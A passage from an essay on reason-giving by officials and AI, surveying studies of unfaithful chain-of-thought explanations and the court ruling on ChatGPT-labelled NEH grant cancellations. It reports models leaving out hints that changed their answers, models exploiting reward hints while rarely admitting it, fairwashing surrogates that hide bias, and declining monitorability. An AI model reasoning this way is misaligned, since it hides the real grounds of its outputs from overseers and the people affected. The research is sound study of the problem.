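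For the person affected, an honest mistake is better than a pretext, though perhaps not by much. The visa applicant who returns with 8,000 euros has a real chance if the officer sincerely believes that money was the problem. But if the applicant's nationality had made the officer doubtful, the officer may now doubt something else in the file, and be just as sincere about it. The applicant hasn't been lied to, which matters if the duty to give reasons exists to show respect, but she still doesn't know why she was refused.

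Oversight suffers most, because even honest officers could not tell a parliamentary committee whether nationality affects refusals. The committee would have to compare outcomes for similar applicants of different nationalities. The experimenters used the same kind of comparison to discover that the defendant mattered to the judges.

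## AI explanations that do not report what drove the output

Researchers can test an AI model much as they tested the federal judges, by changing one fact in a case and checking whether the written reasons mention it. The model might be a scoring model, which turns facts about an applicant into a number such as a risk score, or a large language model (LLM, the kind behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini), which reads a file and generates text. Either can come with an explanation of its output.

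An explanation is plausible if readers find it convincing, and faithful if it correctly reports what drove the output. "Insufficient assets" is a plausible reason for refusing a visa even if the program that refused it ignored the applicant's assets. A faithful explanation can also be implausible, for example that the program read the applicant's date of birth as her bank balance.

### A second program that imitates the first

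Some scoring models combine hundreds of facts in ways that nobody can follow. To explain such a model, an analyst can build a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates it. The analyst runs the scoring model on many files, records its outputs, and fits a readable model to them, such as a short list of rules. Two well-known tools, LIME and SHAP, explain one decision at a time by fitting a simple model to cases close to it.

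Analysts usually judge a surrogate model by its fidelity, the share of files on which it gives the same answer as the original model. But two models can reach the same answers from different facts. Suppose a scoring model uses only nationality, and nearly all applicants of the nationality it disfavours, and few others, have low savings. A surrogate that uses only savings will then match the scoring model on almost every file, but it will wrongly attribute the low scores to "insufficient assets".

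Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, showed that a dishonest organisation could use a misleading explanation to make a biased model look fairer, a practice they called fairwashing. They imagined a company that fears an audit of its biased model. The company searches many short rule lists for one that mostly agrees with the model but treats two groups more equally, then shows the auditor that list as the explanation. They tried this on American census data and on criminal records from Florida, and found rule lists that closely matched the biased models but looked considerably fairer.

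Suppose, for example, that a model refuses 200 of 500 applicants from one group and 100 of 500 from another, a gap of 20 percentage points. A surrogate that disagrees with the model in 100 of the 1,000 cases could approve 50 of the applicants the model refused in the first group and refuse 50 of those it approved in the second. The surrogate would then refuse 150 people from each group. If the office published the surrogate's rules, it could truthfully say that they match the model in 90% of cases and refuse both groups at the same rate. An explanation of a single decision is even easier to manipulate, because the surrogate only has to match the model's result in that case.

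Later work made the problem look harder to police. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found that a misleading surrogate built for one set of people could also rationalise later decisions about others, and that the method carried over from one model to another. They proposed measuring the risk by calculating the range of unfairness that high-fidelity surrogates can show. In the example above, a surrogate with 90% fidelity could in principle show any gap from zero to 40 points, so an auditor who sees only one surrogate learns little about the real gap. Even an honest analyst has this range to choose from, and may prefer the surrogate whose rules look most sensible.

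### Reasons that an LLM writes

An LLM generates text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it. Suppose an LLM reads a claimant's file and outputs "refuse", and an official then asks it why. The LLM generates a likely answer, given the file and the word "refuse". This process does not guarantee that the answer will cite whatever in the file led to "refuse". The LLM can write a good explanation the way someone who took no part in the decision could, by finding something in the file that would justify a refusal. Nisbett and Wilson thought people explain their own choices in much the same way.

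Developers now train many LLMs to write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A fact can influence the answer without appearing in this text, even though the text comes first and people can inspect it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models can also keep generating reasoning long after they have locked into an answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes similar work, in which researchers examined a model's internal activity and called the later text "reasoning theater".

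When an official asks an LLM for reasons after it has answered, the explanation clearly came late, like reasons that officials write after announcing a decision. A chain of thought always appears before the answer, but that order does not show whether the outcome was still open when the model wrote it. It may resemble reasons that officials write after settling the outcome but before announcing it.

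A model can argue for an answer that it reached in some other way. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025), models had to answer "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?". They sometimes said yes to both or no to both, each time with a coherent-looking argument. The likely cause was a bias towards "yes" or "no" that did not appear in the arguments. The rate of this mistake reached 13% among commercial models. Reasoning models rarely made it (0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned first), though it is also an easy mistake to avoid.

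### Changing one input at a time

Researchers usually check for faithfulness with a counterfactual test. They run the model on a file and save its decision and explanation, then change only one input and run it again. If the decision changes, the input mattered, and they check whether the explanation mentions it.

Suppose an agency tests an LLM on 200 benefit applications by replacing each applicant's postcode with one from a richer district. The decision changes in 30 cases. Three of the 30 original explanations in those cases mention the postcode, so the acknowledgement rate is 10%. The other 170 explanations are excluded because an explanation need not mention a postcode that didn't affect the decision. *CRoS* (2026), a paper on training models to reason more faithfully, calculates its rate in the same way. It takes the answers that a planted hint changed and calculates the share in which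 the reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence.

An LLM can also give different answers to the same file. If the agency reran the 200 original files unchanged and 10 decisions came out differently, chance might explain about 10 of the 30 changes. The acknowledgement rate could then be as high as 3 out of 20, or 15%.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected 30 responses to each version of a prompt. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misstated what a short piece of code would do in 26 of 30 responses. They suspected that the names "max" and "min" in the code had misled it. When they replaced the names with neutral letters, it made the mistake in only one of 30.

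A counterfactual test can miss an input that was sufficient but not necessary for the output. If an applicant's income and postcode were each enough for the model to refuse, changing the postcode alone has no effect, just as the minister with two sufficient motives would have cancelled the contract with either one alone. The test also covers only the inputs that someone thought to change.

### Hints in exam questions

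Most experiments plant a hint in an exam question so researchers know what changed the answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added misleading features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that these features systematically influenced the models' answers, but the models did not mention them in their reasoning. Those models are long out of date, but researchers still use the design.

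In 2025 Anthropic, which makes Claude, tested models trained to reason at length. Its study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Young reports that when a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was, if anything, longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so readers could not take length as a sign of candour. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised these rates modestly, then stopped helping. When training led models to exploit hints to earn rewards, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

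Young then ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, then again with each of six hints pointing to the same wrong answer. One hint was attributed to a Stanford professor, and another to unauthorised access to the answer key. Young counted a hint as influential only if the model switched to the hinted answer, which happened 10,276 times.

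The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not do clearly better. The rate also varied widely by type of hint. Models acknowledged the stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, but they acknowledged a claim that they had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation only 35.5% of the time. An earlier refusal in a claimant's file might influence a model in a similar way.

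These percentages depend on how researchers measure them. Young had another LLM judge whether each chain of thought acknowledged the hint. A different method, which combined keyword searches with a panel of three LLMs, raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%, and the rate for one model, Qwen3.5-27B, from 68.3% to 98.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its score in Anthropic's, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. No single percentage can therefore measure how faithful LLMs are, but in all the experiments, models often left out something that changed their answer.

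Another of Young's results is more worrying for people who receive decision letters. In a rough keyword search, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. Young takes this as evidence that models suppress what they have recognised. The gap could also have a more innocent explanation, since the instructions asked the model to select one answer, not to explain its choice. Either way, if an agency sends an applicant only the final text, she will miss the influence.

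### Influences that arrive less openly

Files about real people seldom contain anything as blunt as a planted answer. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested subtler influences on 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6, in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. The models received questions on which people disagree, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with information about the user's leanings.

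This information was either a plain summary of the user's preference or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer the preference. It came in the user's message or through a tool, such as document retrieval. For answers that matched the user's preference, Gema and colleagues checked whether the model had recorded a decision to tailor its answer. This test is stricter than checking whether the model mentioned the preference, since a model can mention that the user is conservative without stating that this affected its answer.

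All 15 models recorded such a decision less often when they had to infer the preference, and also when the information came through a tool rather than a message. The gap between messages and tools ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B, and telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably remove it. Some answers may have matched the user's preference by coincidence, so not every missing acknowledgement was unfaithful. Still, an LLM in a benefits office would probably learn about a claimant's ethnicity or politics in the same way, from clues in retrieved documents.

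Visible reasoning may also become a less dependable guide as models improve. In tests of frontier models before release, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found that many of the properties that let overseers catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

### The case in favour of AI explanations

Tests with planted hints become less useful as models learn to ignore the hints, because fewer answers change. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases, as a faithful explanation should.

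In their experiment, a model makes a judgment, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains it. An observer, which is another LLM, then predicts the model's answer for a slightly different patient, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

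If the explanation raises the observer's accuracy from 70% to 79%, the score is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%. A useless explanation scores zero, and a misleading one scores below zero.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Every model's explanations helped, with scores from 11% to 37%, which is good evidence that the explanations are informative. The researchers also swapped in explanations by other models that had given the same answer. These helped too, but the models' own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher, depending on the model family. Models therefore seem to have some knowledge of their own decisions that other models lack, but most of the benefit came from information that another model could have supplied.

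Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, were so misleading that every observer predicted the wrong answer. One such explanation came from a dilemma about a car that would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so its choice killed the men in both versions, though its stated principle had nothing to do with sex.

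That example resembles a refusal letter that cites money when nationality decided the case, but it was not typical. When models predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were more likely after changes to education or occupation, but not after changes to race or sex. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the problem was mostly models' difficulty describing how they used relevant facts, not concealed social bias. An agency would still have to look for cases like the car example, since the average score would not reveal them.

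*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) is less favourable. It tested how three LLMs decide whether two database records describe the same person or thing, as an agency might when it merges lists of claimants. Across ten datasets, the models' explanations were often unstable and only weakly faithful to what drove their decisions. Established methods of explaining a model from outside were more trustworthy but very expensive to run on LLMs. A hybrid method that started from the LLM's own explanation matched their quality at as little as a tenth of the cost.

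An agency also cannot yet rely on looking inside the model to find out what drove its output. Karvonen and colleagues gave an LLM three tools for interpreting another model's internal activity, then asked it to predict how changes to a prompt would affect that model. None of the tools improved its predictions. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests where researchers had planted the behaviour to be found.

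### Credit for writing a rationale

An LLM can also write the reasons for a decision that a person made. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, argues that researchers give LLMs too much credit for accounts of human decisions. Wang separates predicting what someone will choose, generating a rationale for the choice, and explaining it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

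1. An account explains a decision only if evidence connects it to what produced or shaped the decision.
2. The usual evidence for LLM explanations is that the model predicts choices well and that its rationales sound convincing.
3. A program that predicts choices from correlations, combined with one that writes persuasive text about any choice, could do equally well on both counts without identifying a cause.
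4. So the usual evidence supports credit for prediction and for generating rationales, but not yet for explanation.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which Wang illustrates with experiments in which people choose between gambles. An LLM may correctly predict that someone will refuse a bet and attribute the refusal to loss aversion, the tendency to mind losses more than equal gains. But the person may just dislike risk in general. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher could present the same amounts as gains instead of losses and check whether the choice changes as loss aversion predicts.

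Wang accepts that a rationale can be useful for communication, but distinguishes this from identifying why the decision happened. The distinction matters even when a rationale helps its reader understand or contest a decision, which some people consider explanation enough. The visa applicant whose letter cited "insufficient assets" saved for a year in response, although a lack of assets was not why she was refused.

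Wang suggests several checks, including swapping the outcome. If an officer refuses a visa and asks an LLM to draft the reasons, a tester could give the LLM the same file, say that the officer granted the visa, and ask again. If the LLM justifies the opposite decision just as convincingly, the quality of its first draft is no evidence that it captured the officer's thinking. A good lawyer could also argue for either decision, and nobody would read the lawyer's brief to find out why the officer decided as they did.

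### *Chenery* and written-out reasoning

In *Iterative Reasoning, Arbitrary Results*, a post on the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, the law clerk Ping asks whether a chain of thought could satisfy American administrative law when an agency uses AI to decide cases. Ping argues that the AI tool must use the evidence accurately, explain its decisions in enough detail that someone could in theory reproduce them, and give explanations that have "fidelity to the actual reasoning process". Ping bases the last condition on *Chenery*. Because agencies generally may not defend a decision with later justifications, their models should ideally describe the steps they really took.

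Ping considers chain of thought too immature a method for giving the reasons behind a decision, although it seems well suited to the task. Models sometimes reason soundly and then give an answer that departs from that reasoning. Writing out the steps reduces the number of fabricated claims but can make the remaining ones harder to detect. People also tend to trust automated systems too much, and a plausible explanation may stop them from looking further.

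Ping is right to want faithful explanations, but *Chenery* supports that demand less than the post suggests. The rule concerns when an agency gives its reasons, and a chain of thought issued with the decision meets that requirement whether or not it drove the output. Faithfulness matters less to the *Chenery* rule than to the purposes of the duty to give reasons, such as letting people rebut the actual ground of a decision.

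The law on pretext does not easily solve this problem either, because an agency that has never tested its model does not know whether the model's explanations are true.

### People are unreliable reporters too

A natural reply is that this standard would also disqualify human officials. People in the photograph experiment explained choices they had never made, and federal judges left the defendant's characteristics out of their opinions. If we accept reasons from people who cannot always report why they made a decision, it seems unfair to reject an LLM's reasons on the same ground.

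Wang thinks the comparison supports caution, since psychologists treat what people say about their decisions as data to check, not as direct evidence of what caused them. The comparison does refute the argument that an office should prefer human reasons because they are always faithful. But an officer's blind spot affects only the files she handles, while a model's can affect every application if the department uses that model for all of them.

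The model's consistency also makes the problem easier to find. A tester can rerun the visa applicant's file with 8,000 euros instead of 4,000, then with a different nationality, and repeat each version 30 times. This wouldn't work with an officer, who would remember the file. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that a complete investigation, with 5 to 15 such experiments, costs about one or two dollars, so an agency could run 10,000 investigations for about $20,000 at most. Their system also searches for unexpected behaviour on its own, which can help when testers have not thought to vary a detail such as the postcode.

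This is a strong argument for using models that outsiders can test, but it does not make the models' explanations trustworthy. Tests could show that the postcode changes 15% of decisions, while the letters may still give income as the reason. The results also apply only to the model and instructions tested, so the agency would have to repeat the tests after an update. Training might eventually make models' explanations match what drives their decisions. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether a given change to a prompt would alter their own behaviour, and the skill carried over to new kinds of cases. Training them to explain their behaviour in their own words gave mixed results.

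A more direct defence of written reasoning is that models sometimes need it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* notes that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task. In experiments from 2023 that Young describes, Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested how much a model relied on its reasoning by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes, then checking whether the answer changed. The model's reliance varied considerably from task to task.

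An LLM that calculates a benefit from twelve months of irregular earnings may need to write down the monthly sums. If a tester changes one of the sums and the award changes to match, the written calculation helped produce the award. A model needs no such working to decide whether a visitor will go home at the end of her stay, and could answer in one word. The argument for trusting written reasoning is therefore weakest for the broad judgments that officers most often explain with boilerplate. Even in the benefits case, the sums could be correct and necessary while the claimant's postcode influenced which expenses the model accepted.

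## Grants cancelled with reasons written by ChatGPT

In March 2025 American officials asked ChatGPT to make one of these broad judgments, whether a project related to "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI), for more than a thousand humanities projects. In early April the government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), the federal agency that funds work in subjects such as history and literature. Scholarly associations and individual writers sued. On 7 May 2026 Judge Colleen McMahon ruled the cancellations unlawful in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*. Her 143-page opinion draws on emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony, so we can compare what the officials told the grantees with what they wrote to each other.

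### How the officials chose the grants

NEH normally takes a long time to award a grant. Expert panels, staff and a council of private citizens all review an application before the chairman decides. The agency had hardly ever cancelled a grant. An official who had worked there for about twenty years could remember only "a couple" of cases, and the ones he described involved grantees who had broken the terms of their grants.

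In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with DEI, environmental justice or "gender ideology", as far as the law allowed. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) reviewed the awards made since January 2021, when President Biden took office, and rated each award's connection to these subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable.

On 12 March Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that Trump had created by executive order, met NEH's leaders. Neither man had previous experience of government or of awarding grants. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay" and "equality" and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". On the day of the meeting, Cavanaugh sent the acting chairman, Michael McDonald, a list of 1,295 grants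 from Biden's term with about $322 million still unspent.

Fox then turned to the grants that NEH staff had marked not applicable. He gave ChatGPT each project's short description and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer in under 120 characters, beginning with yes or no and then giving an explanation. Fox did not define DEI, and he later admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

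One of the projects was "How the City Became Plastic", a history of how the plastics industry got American cities to rewrite their building codes and waste programmes between 1950 and 1980. ChatGPT answered yes, explaining that the industry had influenced municipal officials in favour of plastics, and ended with "#DEI". This is a fair summary of the project, but nothing in it connects plastics with diversity, equity or inclusion. ChatGPT also said yes to an edition of ancient Roman laws, because it "contributes to understanding Roman history and law".

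McMahon suspected that ChatGPT was supplying whatever the user seemed to want, though it did answer no for some projects. The wording of the question may explain the answers just as well, since almost anything relates "at all" to an undefined term. The format also made the explanations less reliable, because ChatGPT had to give its verdict before writing each one.

Fox pasted the answers into a spreadsheet column headed "DEI Rationale", combined them with the staff ratings and sent the lists to McDonald. He did not tell McDonald that ChatGPT had written the rationales. McDonald later testified that he did not consider AI an appropriate tool for choosing grants to cancel.

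On 1 April McDonald wrote to Fox that there was "no justification" for cancelling a project when the rationale made clear that it had no DEI component, but he added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh did not need to persuade him, and they rejected his advice. The written rationales had partly served their purpose, because a reader who knew the subject could see that some of them did not support cancellation.

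They also gave McDonald a false reason for hurrying. On 31 March Fox told him they were "getting pressure from the top". Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied no such pressure, and called the message a "time pressure tactic".

### What the letter said

DOGE staff drafted the cancellation letters and sent them between 1 and 3 April from an email address outside NEH. Each letter ended with McDonald's name as an electronic signature, which he had not typed.

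In one version of the termination notice, NEH told grantees that their grant no longer served the agency's "needs and priorities" and materially failed to comply with its terms. NEH also said it was moving its money "in a new direction in furtherance of the President's agenda". The notice cited as authority a February order about cutting activities that no statute requires, not the January orders behind the staff review. It did not mention DEI or give any reason specific to the project.

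The letter is boilerplate and fails the substitution test. Only the application number changed from one grantee to the next, so the historian of plastics and the editor of Roman laws received the same reasons. Most of the wording is too vague to be false. For example, in a sense, any grant the President's appointees disliked no longer fit the agency's priorities.

The claim about compliance is worse, because the officials must have known that non-compliance was not why they had picked these grants. They had looked only at short project descriptions and had not found that any particular grantee had broken the terms. This part of the letter therefore fits the definition of a pretext, although McMahon did not decide the case on that basis. The signature was also misleading about who had made the decision, and McMahon called McDonald's name a "fig leaf".

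### What the spreadsheet said

Unlike the letter, the spreadsheet gave a separate reason for each project. Fox had these reasons before the letters went out, so they were not after-the-fact under *Chenery*.

It is harder to tell whether ChatGPT wrote the reasons after the outcome was settled. Fox testified that he was looking for more grants to put "[o]n the road to termination" and used ChatGPT "[t]o highlight why" a grant might relate to DEI. McDonald understood that the aim was a "clean slate". This sounds like a search for justifications. But McMahon found that the officials had marked 1,057 grants as DEI and cancelled them "on that basis and that basis alone". Cavanaugh agreed that no grant related to DEI could go on the list of grants to keep.

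Judging by the totals, ChatGPT's answers seem to have made less difference than this implies. The officials listed about 1,477 grants to cancel, roughly 420 of which had no DEI mark. They spared only about 40 grants from Biden's term, so they cancelled about 91% of the 460 or so unmarked grants. A yes from ChatGPT was enough to end a grant, and grants that got a no were rarely spared. The history of plastics would probably have lost its money whatever ChatGPT answered, especially as most of the grants spared were for archival projects such as the papers of George Washington. For many grants, then, the rationale was close to a post hoc one, written after the outcome was settled but before anyone announced it.

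The lawyer Jordan Ascher (2026) claims in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* that DOGE adopted ChatGPT's outputs as the basis for more than 1,400 cancellations. The same figures qualify this claim, because the officials needed no rationale about DEI for the 420 unmarked grants.

### What the court found

McMahon found that the officials cancelled the grants actually because they thought the projects were connected with DEI or because they objected to them as awards from Biden's term. Both reasons applied to the grant for the history of plastics.

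The officials left the first ground out of the letters, but they did not hide it for long. In May 2025 DOGE announced on X that NEH would in future fund "non-DEI, pro-America causes". In court, the government's lawyers said they did not dispute that officials had cancelled grants for their perceived relation to DEI. The episode was therefore not entirely a pretext. The letter grantees received was uninformative and contained one false claim, but the government was fairly open elsewhere about part of what it was doing.

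The lawyers also told the court that the cancellations served other aims, including rewarding merit and ending preferential treatment. McMahon found no evidence that either aim had meaningfully influenced the decision. The officials had not compared the merits of any projects, and could not have done so from the descriptions they used. These justifications are the clearest post hoc rationales in the case, since lawyers offered them long after the officials announced the decision.

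### How the evidence came out

The government first gave the court 27 documents, all from NEH, as the administrative record. They did not show who had chosen which grants to cancel or by what criteria, and they contained nothing about keyword searches or ChatGPT.

In December 2025 McMahon ruled that this record was incomplete. She ordered the government to complete it and allowed the plaintiffs to seek further evidence. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, and Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald testified under oath. McMahon later wrote that the government had misrepresented the first record as complete and had not searched for documents in good faith. As in the census case, the record the government chose to file had left out the most revealing material.

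In an earlier ruling in 2025, McMahon had found that the plaintiffs were likely to win on free speech but had not shown they were likely to win on their claim that DOGE lacked authority to cancel the grants. After seeing new evidence of how the officials worked, she decided that claim in the plaintiffs' favour.

The plaintiffs were also fortunate that Fox had kept ChatGPT's answers in a spreadsheet. He and Cavanaugh also used the messaging app Signal, which automatically deleted some of their messages. The plaintiffs asked for sanctions over the loss, but McMahon refused because they had won without the messages and had not proved that anyone meant to keep evidence from the court.

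The exchanges with ChatGPT left far more evidence than an official would have left by reading a thousand descriptions and deciding each one in his head. Ascher describes them as a "smoking gun", extremely rare in constitutional cases. An LLM can therefore make it easier to discover why officials acted, as long as somebody keeps the prompts and answers and a court can obtain them. Canada's immigration department, by contrast, deletes officers' working notes in Chinook every day. Even when the exchanges were kept, a grantee who did not sue would have had only the letter.

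### What the judgment rests on

McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs on three grounds. First, the cancellations violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. NEH pays private people to express their own ideas, and the government may not withdraw that money because it dislikes a viewpoint or associates the grantee with a political opponent.

The cancellations also violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, because the officials had used race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex and sexual orientation to select grants for cancellation. Finally, DOGE had acted without legal authority, because Congress gave power over these grants to NEH's chairman and no statute gave DOGE any.

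She declared the cancellations void and permanently barred the government from enforcing them. She also ordered it to withdraw the letters and notify every affected grantee. She did not order it to pay the money, and NEH may still cancel a grant on lawful grounds specific to that grant.

None of the three grounds is a failure to give adequate reasons. The plaintiffs had also made that complaint, arguing that cancelling grants en masse, without considering each one, was arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute behind the *State Farm* test. McMahon did not decide this claim.

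McMahon left it open because two emergency orders from the Supreme Court in 2025 suggested that at least some claims of this kind about cancelled grants are contract disputes, which belong in the Court of Federal Claims. That court hears claims for money against the government and has no general power to make an agency reverse a decision. The writers' group conceded that the orders "appear to foreclose" their claim in an ordinary federal court, but reserved the right to raise it on appeal. Since the plaintiffs had already won the same relief on other grounds, she chose to wait for the Supreme Court to settle the question.

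The duty to give reasons still contributed to the result. When McMahon ordered the government to complete the record, she relied on the rules for reviewing agency decisions under that Act, including *State Farm*. She reasoned that a court cannot assess an agency's explanation without seeing the material the agency used. She never decided the claim under the Act, but it helped produce the evidence for the claims that succeeded. The plaintiffs might have obtained the same documents through their constitutional claims alone, but the order did not depend on those claims.

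The judgment does not decide whether "#DEI" is an adequate reason for cancelling a grant for a history of plastics. The label's accuracy did not matter to the free speech ruling, because the officials had acted on what they took the project's viewpoint to be. The absurdity of the rationale would have been central to the undecided claim.

Suppose instead that an agency head with full authority asked an LLM whether each project related "at all" to outdated technology, and cancelled the grant for the history of plastics because the answer was yes. The decision might involve no disfavoured viewpoint, no discrimination and no dispute about who had the power to make it. The historian's best argument would be that the reason made no sense, and perhaps no court could both hear that argument and restore the grant.

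Courts are still deciding whether they can order agencies to pay out grants. *Appeals court blocks Trump's mass freeze on Biden-era grants* (Guillén, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court ruled against a freeze on thousands of environmental and infrastructure grants but said it could not force agencies to pay them. In October the government was making the same jurisdictional argument in its appeal over research funding (*Trump Administration Asks Appeals Court to Restore Harvard Funding Cuts*, Harvard Magazine, 2026).

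### Whose reasons they were

The government argued that if anyone had classified grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. According to the government, Fox had used the tool only to bring out the context of each grant, and its answers were an "intermediary step".

McMahon rejected this argument. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion, then adopted the answers wholesale. Neither Fox nor the government's lawyers could point to any grant that Fox had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT's rationale. She compared the argument to the excuse of a lawyer who files a brief full of invented cases and blames the software. She held that when officials adopt an AI system's classifications as part of an official action, those classifications are "the Government's own for constitutional purposes".

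This settles who is responsible for the text, but not whether it gives the real reasons for the decision. If Fox pasted in the answers without reviewing them, he acted on the word "yes". The explanation that followed did not record his thinking, and it may not have described what caused ChatGPT to output "yes" either.

McMahon sometimes relied too heavily on these explanations. She took rationales such as "The book explores a Black-led project" to show that ChatGPT had flagged grants solely because of race. Her comparison of two projects about veterans is better evidence. ChatGPT flagged discussions of Chinese American veterans' experiences but not a programme on war literature for veterans in West Texas. The projects differed in other ways, so deleting "Chinese American" from the first description and running it again would have been a stricter test.

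However, her conclusion about the officials does not depend on ChatGPT's explanations. Fox had chosen the search terms that named particular groups, and he defended the results under oath. When lawyers asked him why a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans after the Civil War, counted as DEI, he said, "It's focused on a singular race."

Ascher concludes that agencies should use LLMs only where accountable officials can meaningfully check the output. That would not have been enough at NEH, because the people who controlled the outcome ignored McDonald, the accountable official, when he objected that some of the rationales gave no ground for cancelling a grant.

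The case has gone to the federal appeals court in New York. That court is considering whether the cancellations violated the right to equal protection, according to *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, a summary by the Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group. The scholarly associations have a separate appeal, filed in August 2025 after McMahon dismissed their claims about NEH's closed programmes and staff cuts.

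## Whether an official may adopt reasons that AI wrote

Judge McMahon's ruling in the humanities grants case makes officials responsible for the AI classifications they adopt, but it doesn't specify what they must do before signing text that AI wrote.

Suppose three benefits officers each refuse a claim in a letter that an LLM wrote. Anna reads the file, concludes that the claimant's savings exceed the limit, and asks the LLM to turn her notes into clear prose. Ben asks the LLM for a draft decision, then reads the file, checks the sums against the bank statements, and signs because he agrees. Carla reads only the draft, finds it sensible and signs. Anna has had help with drafting, and Ben has adopted a draft after examining the case. Carla is rubber-stamping, which means approving a proposed decision without examining its merits.

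The three letters may be identical, so nobody can tell the officers apart by reading them. The officers differ in whether they would have signed an equally well-written draft approving the claim. Carla would have signed it, but Anna would not, because she had already decided to refuse the claim. Ben would have rejected it if the savings were plainly over the limit, but in a close case he might have agreed with whichever draft he saw first.

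### The duty to consider personally

The American law professor Frank Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*, argues that officials may not delegate their thinking. He relies mainly on an Australian case, *Tickner v Chapman*, about a plan to build on land that First Nations women considered sacred. A statute required a government minister to consider the representations people had made about the land, but the minister relied on a summary of the key ones instead of considering them directly.

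Justice Burchett wrote that staff could help the minister find out what the documents contained, but that the minister had to weigh them himself and could not "simply rely on an assessment of their worth made by others". Justice Kiefel thought even a summary was not enough, because a minister who reads one is considering someone else's view of the representations. Carla fails both judges' tests, and Ben passes if he forms his own view. An officer who carefully weighed an accurate summary might satisfy Burchett but not Kiefel.

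Pasquale does not apply the stricter test literally. In another Australian case the submissions ran to more than 700 pages, and he thinks it would be excessive to make a minister read them all, but that the minister must personally consider the core arguments that could decide the case. If there are too many cases for that, he thinks the government should appoint more decision-makers. He would also let a computer handle simple, low-stakes matters, such as a sport fishing licence, if people can appeal to a human.

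*Tickner* depended on a statute that told one minister to "consider" certain documents, so it doesn't establish a general duty. Pasquale also cites the legal scholar Yee-Fui Ng, who describes a British and Australian doctrine that lets people challenge an official who relies on technology instead of exercising discretion. Ng notes that American law has no such doctrine. American courts ask for an explanation, and Pasquale suggests that the word "articulate" in the *State Farm* test implies that somebody has thought about it. That is a weak basis for a personal duty, because an agency can articulate a rationale that its staff wrote. The *Morgan* rule also usually stops challengers from asking what the agency's head read.

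### An award based on invented authorities

The Quebec Superior Court applied similar ideas to AI in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026). Centre de Santé Osman, which provides housing for adults in care, claimed about $1.2 million from a Montréal health authority for places it had kept available. Their agreement required Osman or its trade association to give written notice of a dispute within 90 days, but the association gave notice nearly three years after the authority refused to pay. In August 2025 an arbitrator, a private decision-maker chosen by the parties, dismissed the claim as too late.

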